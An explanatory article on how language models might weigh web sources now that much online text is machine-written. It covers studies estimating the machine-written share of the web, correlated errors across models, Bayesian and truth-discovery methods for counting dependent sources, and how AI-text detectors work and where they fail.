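# How language models should weigh sources when much of the web is machine-written

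## What source trust means for a model, and how much of the web is machine-written

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what a model can state about the world comes from the public web, and language models have written a growing share of the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Whether that should change how much weight a web page gets depends partly on which of two routes the page takes to reach the model.

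### Two routes from page to answer

One way web text reaches a model is through training. Programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they find. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a bulk copy of the web roughly once a month, and developers filter these copies into a corpus, the collection of text used to train a model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token of the corpus. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. After training, all that remains of a page is a slight change in the weights, mixed with the changes from every other page. Developers usually remove web addresses before training, so a sentence from a medical journal looks much like one from a supplement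 seller.

The other route is retrieval. When someone asks a question, the system searches the web and adds some of the documents it finds to the prompt, the text from which the model composes its answer. The source may still be visible, because the prompt can include each document's address, publisher and date. The model can also compare the documents, since they appear together in the prompt.

A model's trust in a source is how far the source's text moves the model's answers. For sources in the training data, developers largely settle this before anyone asks a question, through what they keep in the corpus and how often a claim recurs there, and they cannot easily withdraw trust from one source afterwards. When a model retrieves sources to answer a question, it weighs each one afresh, and a bad page can affect its answers only while the page is in the prompt.

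A text's provenance is its origin, including its author or generating model, its publisher, its date and the sources it draws on. Source reliability is how often a source's claims are true on a given kind of question. A football club's website, for example, may be reliable on kick-off times but unreliable on whether the manager is about to lose the job. Calibrated trust matches how often the source is right. If a site's statements about drug doses prove correct nine times in ten, a model with calibrated trust would treat the next one as about 90 percent likely to be correct, before considering any other evidence.

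### Machine-written, false and copied

Machine text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. It can be true, and text written by a person can be false. A chatbot might write up a dental practice's opening hours correctly, while a local historian typing from memory might write that a bridge opened in 1887 when it opened in 1878. Copying is a separate issue. If forty news sites reprint one agency's report of a factory fire, a reader still has only one source for it, whether or not the report is correct.

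All of this can happen on one page. For example, a content farm might have a model paraphrase the historian's article two hundred times. But a test for one property is weak evidence about the others. A detector, which estimates from wording alone whether a text is machine-written, might well flag the dentist's opening hours but not the wrong date for the bridge.

### How much of the web is machine text

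In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Recent measurements of text are well below that, ranging from a tenth to a half. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2019 and August 2026. They included pages in any language from which a program could extract at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. This rule excludes login screens and bare menus, and 58 percent of the archive's captures meet it. They sorted domains (site names such as example.org) into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the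 other domains linking to a site. They sampled from every tier and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl.

Their main addition is a correction for detector error. Let *p* be the true share of machine text, *s* the share of machine pages that a detector catches, and *e* its false positive rate, the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. The share of pages it flags, *f*, is then

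*f* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *e*, which gives *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

If *s* is 70 percent and *e* is 5 percent, for example, a flag rate of 20 percent implies a true share of 23 percent, and a flag rate of 5 percent implies no machine text at all. Such a detector overcounts machine text when it is rare and undercounts it when it is common. Visokay and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model with two detectors, letting the error rates vary with the kind of page. They estimated false positives from crawls made before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake, and misses from collections of known machine text.

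An estimated 23.6 percent of web pages contained machine-written text in August 2026, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In the most linked-to tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained machine text. The figure was 27.5 percent in the least linked-to tier, which is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. It was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English, though the estimate for pages with no English ranged from about 13 to 18 percent under different assumptions. Government and university domains (.gov and .edu) were at about 6 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for .com.

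The narrow interval around 23.6 percent understates the real uncertainty. No crawl after 2022 can be assumed to contain only human-written pages, so a rising flag rate can mean more machine text or a detector that makes more mistakes on newer writing. The estimate depends on the assumption that the detector's error rates shifted once, after the control crawls ended, and then stayed constant. Variants of the model that kept this assumption gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent. A small pilot instead allowed the false positive rate to vary from crawl to crawl. It fit the data about as well, but the final estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much variation was allowed, and the late rise became a decline. The data probably cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so both the August 2026 level and the acceleration should be treated as conditional on the single shift.

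*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by Pew Research Center in August 2026, gives a much lower number from the same archive. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls and ran them through Open Pangram, one of the two detectors that Visokay's team used. They did not correct for the detector's errors. In the July 2026 crawl, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of machine authorship. Many pages in that crawl are older than ChatGPT, and among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35 percent. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, so the second figure rests on at most 1,500 pages. As Pew acknowledges, these are not a random subset of the web. News sites and blogs tend to date their pages more often than, for example, a plumber's website does.

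Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They took 33 monthly samples of addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They kept only English pages, at most one per site, so that large sites counted no more than small ones. They then ran the longest paragraph of each page through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. By mid-2025 it classed roughly 35 percent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, again without correction.

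The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite selected 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each with a publication date and at least 100 words, and averaged the results of three detectors. Machine text made up 35.9 percent of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025. A year later it was 49.9 percent, so the share had stopped growing. Graphite suspects that publishers found such articles do badly in search, though it cannot test that by counting articles.

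| Study | What it counted | Date | Detector error | Machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | Corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | Raw | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Raw | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each | Mid-2025 | Raw | 35% |
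| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2026 | Raw, average of three detectors | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

The web holds decades of human writing, which lowers the machine-written share in any count of all pages. This also explains how the share of new articles can stay flat while the share of all pages climbs. If an archive of 100 pages includes 10 machine-written ones and gains 20 new pages, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share rises from 10 percent to about 17. But with a steady inflow, that climb would slow as the share approached half, so the inflow cannot by itself produce the acceleration in the Visokay estimates. Perhaps the machine-written share of small-business pages, which Graphite left out, is still rising toward that of articles, or owners are rewriting old pages. Part of the acceleration may also come from detector drift.

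The age of the pages cannot explain the gap between 10 percent in the Pew sample and 32.8 percent for English-only pages in the Visokay study, since both teams counted old and new pages from Common Crawl. The rule about main text matters, because Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English captures if main text were not extracted. Pew's 10 percent falls below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

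Researchers also define machine text differently. Graphite counted an article only if most of it looked machine-written or machine-assisted, while Pew's cut-off was a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine). A lot of writing is partly human and partly machine. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI for the outline, the draft or the edit, and that no single percentage describes this well.

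Pew's researchers are somewhat reassured that their 35 percent figure matches that of Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because both teams used detectors from one company, Pangram. Pew also set its cut-off so that the open detector would agree closely with a commercial one. Like the news sites in the factory fire example, the detectors aren't independent sources. Visokay and colleagues left a third detector, Pangram 4, out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same texts as the open version, and including it "would count the same evidence twice". Graphite's other two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, come from different companies and show a similar trend, so they support the plateau better than another Pangram reading would.

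For training, the count of all pages is more useful because it is closest to what a raw crawl contains before developers filter it. A question about last month's news draws on new pages, of which probably between a third and a half are machine-written. But search engines do not pick pages at random, and Graphite reports from a separate study that machine-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT.

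### Whether false statements have increased

None of these percentages measures error. Dolezal and colleagues tried to measure it, though their result is easy to overstate. In their survey of US adults, 75 percent leaned toward agreeing that they meet false information more often as AI content spreads. To check this against the web, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, extract up to five checkable claims from each site, such as dates and statistics. They then paid 50 people, recruited online, to search for evidence and mark each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. They defined each month's error rate as the share of that month's claims that the checkers marked as refuted.

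Months with more machine-written text did not have higher error rates, although they should have if that text were filling the web with falsehoods. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19), with a p-value of 0.27, so chance alone would often produce a correlation of that size.

The sample was small. Fifty checkers with five articles each make at most 250 article checks. That is seven or eight articles a month, containing at most about 38 claims. Suppose that one claim in ten is wrong on human pages and two in ten on machine pages. As the machine share rose from zero to 35 percent, the monthly error rate would rise from 10 to 13.5 percent. With only 38 claims, chance would typically move the monthly rate by about 5 points in either direction. The checks could therefore easily have missed an error rate twice as high on machine pages as on human ones.

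The design has other limits that more checkers would not fix. It compares months, so it cannot show whether the machine-written pages in a given month were more or less accurate than the human-written ones. It also counts only refuted claims as errors. If a model invents a detail about an obscure village hall, the checker may find nothing about it and record the claim as lacking evidence. The researchers say in their abstract that they found no significant evidence of a decline in accuracy, which is fair. But 250 checks cannot support their later remark that accuracy "may not be a concern in online discourse at present".

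*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found that two detectors, set to a 1 percent false positive rate, flagged over 5 percent of newly created English Wikipedia articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and often promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. This justifies some suspicion of machine text on Wikipedia, where an author who skips the usual work may also skip the sourcing. But the study compared the articles' quality, not their truth, so it gives no error rate, and its findings may not apply to a company's help pages.

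Dolezal and colleagues have firmer results on how similar websites are to one another. They used a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Sites classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 percent more similar to one another than other sites were, and similarity was higher in months with more machine text (correlation 0.47, p = 0.004). Pages may be similar because they cover the same popular subjects, not because they are copies. But if many of them restate what a few models already produce, ten agreeing pages may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, even if all ten are true.

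## How much a source's word should count

If ten web pages give the same answer, how much a language model should believe it depends on how often such pages are right and whether they reached it independently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, quantifies the effect of both.

### What one report is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80 percent. In this form the rule is

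odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make this report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same report if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

Suppose someone thinks a museum is equally likely to be open or closed on Mondays, then finds a page that lists it as open. If the page is right 80 percent of the time whichever answer is true, it would list the museum as open with probability 0.8 if the museum is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the odds that the museum is open become 4 to 1. A listings site that prints "open daily" for every museum would be right about most of them, but its ratio would be 1 because it would print the same words in either case.

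Now suppose ten such pages say yes. If they are independent, meaning that a mistake on one page doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, their ratios multiply, and the odds rise by a factor of 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576. If nine of the pages are rewrites of the first, they would say yes whether or not the first page was right. Each rewrite therefore has a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

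When pages are neither fully independent nor certain to err together, how much their word should count depends on how they came to resemble each other. Suppose that ten pages, and any source they share, are each right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that the errors of any two pages have a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the pages always err together. At least two arrangements fit that description. In one, there is a 25 percent chance that all ten pages repeat a single source and a 75 percent chance that all ten did their own work. In another, each page separately has a 50 percent chance of repeating one hidden source and otherwise does its own work.

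| Ten pages that all say yes | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,048,576 | 99.9999% |
| Nine rewrites of one page | 4 | 80% |
| 25% chance that all ten repeat one source | 5.6 | 85% |
| Each page has a 50% chance of repeating one source | 231 | 99.6% |

In both of the last two rows, all ten pages agree on a true answer about 28 percent of the time. They all agree on a false one 5 percent of the time if copying is all or nothing, but 0.12 percent of the time if each page copies separately, because then several pages that did their own work must also be wrong.

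Pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to determine how much unanimous agreement should count. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, pools with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model is wrong at once. A calculation for partly dependent pages has to assume something about the whole group. The calculation here assumes a pattern of copying and a reliability for the shared source, and it treats pages as equally likely to copy wrong answers and right ones.

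If machine-written pages are right as often as human ones, a single page keeps its ratio of 4. But agreement among pages is much weaker evidence when many of them come from one model, or from several models that make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

It is easy to decide how much weight to give rewrites of one page, but harder to decide how much to give pages that different companies' models wrote without seeing each other's work.

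*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where questions have up to ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

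Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and people would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by measuring how often other models converge on the same wrong answer to each question. Kim's measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while this one takes all the cases where at least one model is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. The result depends on how often the models fail together and how often they then agree. Both matter to someone comparing web pages. If two models fail on the same questions but give different answers, their disagreement at least reveals a problem.

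Language models often agree even when they are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared error into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* models with an average error correlation *r*, the effective number of independent votes is

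*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*).

The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

This formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, and it would be a mistake to use its result as an exponent in Bayes' rule. For example, ten pages with a correlation of 0.25 have 3.1 effective votes, and 4 to the power of 3.1 is a little over 70, which matches neither the 5.6 nor the 231 in the table.

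Newer models still seem to have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses. Each was 91 to 93 percent accurate on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors by these models and Google's frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by smaller open-weight models. The smaller models therefore added some independence, but they were only about 66 percent accurate, so each of their votes was worth much less.

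For just two sources, the pairwise correlation is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept the same false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims. Take two pages that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong 13 percent of the time and both right 73 percent of the time, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 5.6. Two independent pages would have a ratio of 16, and a page and its copy a ratio of 4. If the correlation from the judging test carried over to web pages, a second page from a different company's model would add little.

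Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

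These numbers may not apply directly to the web. Most come from tests with a fixed set of answers, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong than a written article does. Some "shared errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested answered D to a science question whose listed answer is B. The evidence from open-ended writing is mixed. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, 55 percent of the modules that models made up were made up by more than one model, compared with only 25 percent of their other inventions. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that stronger models such as GPT-5 have more distinct patterns of error, though a model that makes few errors also has fewer to share.

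People share misconceptions too, so models should be compared with human writers. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice as many as panels of models. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Even so, it suggests that replacing ten human authors with ten models would reduce the independent evidence, even with no fall in accuracy.

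### What cheap text does to old clues

Readers and search engines have also used clues that do not require checking a claim. A long, fluent, carefully organized page once took hours to write, and someone willing to spend those hours was perhaps also more likely to have looked things up. Economists call such a clue a costly signal. It is informative because a poor source would find it harder or less worthwhile to send.

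By Bayes' rule, good writing is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common on accurate pages than on inaccurate ones. Suppose 60 percent of accurate pages and 20 percent of inaccurate ones are well written. Good writing then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If language models raise both figures to 95 percent, the ratio falls to 1, even though no page has become less accurate.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely programmers' written proposals to employers on Freelancer.com fitted the job. Before language models, employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored as much as a $26 cut in price, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring then reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.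 Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

Employers reading job proposals could learn from bad hires in a way that web readers often cannot, so web readers may be slower to adjust. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that people told machine-written documents from human-written ones with 58 percent accuracy and often rated the machine-written ones as better.

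*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) presents an economic model of academic journals in which authors divide their time between substance and presentation. Tools that make polishing easier draw effort away from substance, but tools that make research easier do the opposite, so the net effect on substance can be positive or negative. A journal whose reviewers look past presentation becomes at least as valuable as before. By the same logic, a publisher that checks its facts should matter more on a web where every site reads well.

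Publishing many pages also used to take effort, so the number of pages was a signal, although never a very good one. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) looked for near-copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them to an article from another outlet. Most of the genuine matches they labelled were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. So even before ChatGPT, counting news reports overstated the number of sources.

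Copies are now easier to disguise. The same detector, which compares runs of five words, caught 92 percent of reprints that had lost their credits, first line and last third. It caught none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded, and none when two other models did the rewording. A different test, which checked whether the later article contained any names that the earlier one lacked, did better. It ranked a machine rewrite as more derivative than an independent report 98 or 99 times in 100. But it recognized only 17 percent of ordinary articles that had drawn on a shared source, and a rewriter can weaken it by inventing a few names.

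### Estimating truth and reliability together

The calculations so far assumed that each page's reliability was known, but usually it isn't. Truth-discovery algorithms try to work out at the same time which claims are true and which sources are reliable, using only a table of which sources make which claims.

The basic loop starts by giving every source the same accuracy, say 80 percent. It uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable each claim is, given the sources for and against it. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of that source's claims, and repeats until the numbers settle. In the common version, a source with accuracy *A* gets a weight of

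ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*)),

where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, a source with 80 percent accuracy has a weight of ln 4. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying by 4 for each page. With ten possible wrong answers the factor is 40, since a mistaken page would rarely land on this particular answer.

The loop works when correct sources agree and mistaken ones differ from each other, but it can fail badly otherwise. For example, three careful sites might each answer all of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while seven other sites publish one model's answers, which are right on 80. On the other 20 questions, the vote is seven to three for the wrong answer, and the first pass puts the odds at 256 to 1 in its favor. It therefore scores the model's sites at 99.9 percent accuracy and the careful sites at 80 percent. The next pass then gives the model's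 sites even more weight.

False reports spread through copying long before language models existed. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect such copying from the claims themselves. Independent sources often agree on a true value, because there is only one, but they rarely agree on the same false value. A shared false value therefore suggests that one source copied the other.

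Suppose that independent sources err 20 percent of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80 percent of its values from its source. Under the paper's formulas, a false value shared by two sources multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while a shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2.

Their algorithm adds this test to the loop and reduces the vote of a likely copier without discarding it, since a copier may find some of its information independently. For example, suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being dependent, and a copier has an 80 percent chance of copying any given value. The first source counts as a full vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote, and the third as 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes.

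The paper illustrates the method with five sources on where five researchers work. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three people, and two more have copied from it. Simple voting gets those three people wrong because it counts the copies as independent votes. Allowing for copying corrects two of the errors, and also estimating each source's accuracy corrects the third. On real bookshop listings, checked against the covers of 100 books, voting found the right authors for 71 percent of the books. Estimating accuracy alone raised this to 79 percent, and adding copy detection raised it to 87 percent. In one simulation where most sources were copiers, estimating accuracy without allowing for copying did worse than simple voting.

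The method assumes that independent sources rarely give the same false answer, and the model comparisons undermine that assumption. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. At that rate, a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. An extension in the 2009 paper treats popular mistakes as weaker evidence of copying. That is fair to two people who share a common misconception, but it would also tend to treat two models as independent and count both votes in full, even though their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is true. Partial copying can also defeat the method. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, six false ones were enough to overturn a true value if they copied only half of their other claims from each other and varied the rest.

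*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery at the scale of the web. Google's system used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from web pages, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Extraction programs make many errors, so the system estimates separately whether the page states a fact and whether the fact is true, so that a site doesn't lose credit because a program misread it.

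The resulting trust scores were almost unrelated to link-based PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Obscure sites are also often accurate. In a sample of 100 sites with high trust scores, the researchers judged 85 to be trustworthy on inspection, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

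Knowledge-Based Trust judges sources by their facts and facts by their sources, and it relies on the web's redundancy "to break the symmetry" between the two. If much of that redundancy comes from one origin, the method favors that origin's claims. The system treated web sources as independent, and the paper leaves detecting copying among billions of them as an open problem.

More elaborate weighting cannot fully solve this from agreement alone. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that also estimates truth and error rates together, on the nine models' answers. It scored 70.7 percent on the main set, against 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote. Gorbett and colleagues show why unlabelled answers are not enough. Two models that accept both "61 is larger than 72" and its opposite have plainly made a shared error, but if they accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers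 look exactly like those of two models that are right.

Some answers therefore have to come from outside the loop. When the Google team set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of facts maintained largely by people, the system's average squared error fell by about half, from 0.105 to 0.054. This may overstate the gain, since Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for scoring. Still, even a modest set of checked facts could have exposed the seven sites in the example above.

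### The case for a blanket discount

Trusting every machine-written page less is a simple policy with some merit. Most pages have little or no track record. Knowledge-Based Trust could extract five or more facts from only about 119 million of over 2 billion pages. When a reader knows nothing about a site, machine origin might be a useful sign that nobody took much care, as it seems to be for new Wikipedia articles.

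"Machine-written" covers very different kinds of text, and their accuracy depends a good deal on which system wrote them and for what task. In *Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, human reviews contained an average of 0.32 false claims, while the averages for different models ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. The models may have made fewer false claims partly because their reviews were more superficial, but the result gives no reason to trust their claims less. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found that the original article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in machine-written summaries, with considerable differences between the three browsers tested. No study yet compares general error rates for machine-written and human-written web pages; the fact-check of new websites described earlier was too small to do so.

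Even if machine-written pages were clearly less accurate on average than human-written ones, that would not justify trusting all of them less. Imagine two publishers with the same number of pages. The first is right 95 percent of the time and uses a model for 10 percent of its pages, while the second is right 60 percent of the time and uses one for 90 percent. Within each publisher, machine-written and human-written pages are equally accurate. Across both publishers, however, machine-written pages are right 63.5 percent of the time and human-written pages 91.5 percent. Judging pages by those totals would place too little trust in the first publisher's machine-written pages and far too much in the second's human-written ones. The real web has some of this pattern, since Visokay and colleagues found much less machine-written text on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

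A blanket discount also corrects the wrong quantity. If machine-written pages were right only 70 percent of the time, one page would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 4, a modest change. But a system that applied this discount to ten rewrites of one page and still counted them separately would multiply the odds by about 4,800, when the correct factor would be 2.3.

It makes more sense to judge a page by its publisher's record on the topic, based on some checked answers, than by whether a machine wrote it. Once a system has that record, machine origin should often add little to its estimate of a single page's accuracy. It can still help when the record is out of date. If a travel site replaced its writers with a model in March, its accuracy up to February is a weaker guide to its newest pages, at least until someone has checked enough of them.

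Origin matters more for counting sources, because the count depends on where the facts came from. Two hundred dental practices might use the same model to write up their opening hours. Each practice supplied its own hours, so the pages contain two hundred separate pieces of information. If two hundred health sites ask that model whether a supplement works and publish the reply, the pages together offer roughly one opinion. A test of the wording alone would flag both groups as machine-written and could not show which one to count as two hundred sources.

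## Detecting machine text from its wording

Most web pages don't record whether a person or a machine wrote them, so anyone who wants to know has to infer it from the words. Some detectors learn the difference between human and machine text from labeled examples. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model.

### Trained classifiers

Open Pangram, which supplied Pew's figures and most of the evidence in the Visokay study, is a classifier. Its developers fine-tuned a small language model, with three billion weights, to grade text instead of continuing it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *EditLens*. They collected reviews, stories, news reports and educational web pages that people had written before 2022, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a counterpart to each text. They also had the models edit the human originals, using 303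 different instructions.

To give each edited text a target score, the best-performing version used a separate program to turn the original and edited texts into vectors (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and measured the distance between them. The classifier learned to predict that score from the edited text alone, because a detector has no access to the draft behind a web page. Given a passage of at least 50 words, it returns a score from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as machine-generated, and anything between as machine-edited.

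The developers do not choose the classifier's features, but some possible clues are easy to find afterwards. The same paper reports that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. The *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's first detector was also trained in rounds, each adding harder examples.

### Perplexity ratios

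*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces Binoculars, a detector that needs no examples of machine text. It runs a passage through two closely related language models and compares two averages.

The first average is the passage's log-perplexity, which is the mean surprise of its tokens. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. Models tend to generate tokens to which other models assign high probability, so machine text usually has low perplexity.

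Low perplexity alone is a poor test for machine text, because perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the result was harder for their model to predict than typical human writing, so a test based on perplexity alone would have classified it as human.

The second average corrects for this. It is the surprise one would expect if a similar model had picked each token, and the Binoculars score is

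score = actual average surprise / expected average surprise.

Suppose both models give "mat" a 60 percent probability of being the next word, "sofa" 30 percent and "ledge" 10 percent. The surprises for these words are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so the expected surprise is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. A writer who always chose "mat" in such situations would score 0.51 / 0.90 = 0.57, and one who always chose "ledge" would score 2.30 / 0.90 = 2.56. An odd subject raises both the average actual surprise and the average expected surprise, so their ratio changes much less. The capybara story scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classed it as machine text.

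The score shows whether a similar model could plausibly have produced the passage, not whether one did. The US Constitution scores 0.76 because models have largely memorized it. Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts, and three scored as machine-written.

### Error rates on real pages

Visokay and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1 percent of the human-written texts in standard test collections. They then ran the detectors on English-only pages crawled before 2022, where almost every flag is a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of these pages and Binoculars 3.0 percent.

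| Pages crawled before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

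Binoculars improves steadily as pages get longer, as expected, because its score averages over more tokens. Open Pangram does worst on the longest pages. Its mistakes also cluster within particular sites, so its results may depend more on page templates, such as repeated menus and product blurbs, than on the prose.

Sensitivity, the share of machine text that a detector catches, is harder to measure because nobody has a labeled sample of machine-written web pages. On RAID, a large English test collection made mostly with models from 2023, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72 percent. On machine text in eight other languages, Open Pangram caught 36.3 percent and Binoculars 15.1 percent. Hans and colleagues had seen the same weakness and suspected that the models inside Binoculars write those languages poorly. The team's validation texts also omit the languages of more than half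 of the non-English pages in the Visokay sample.

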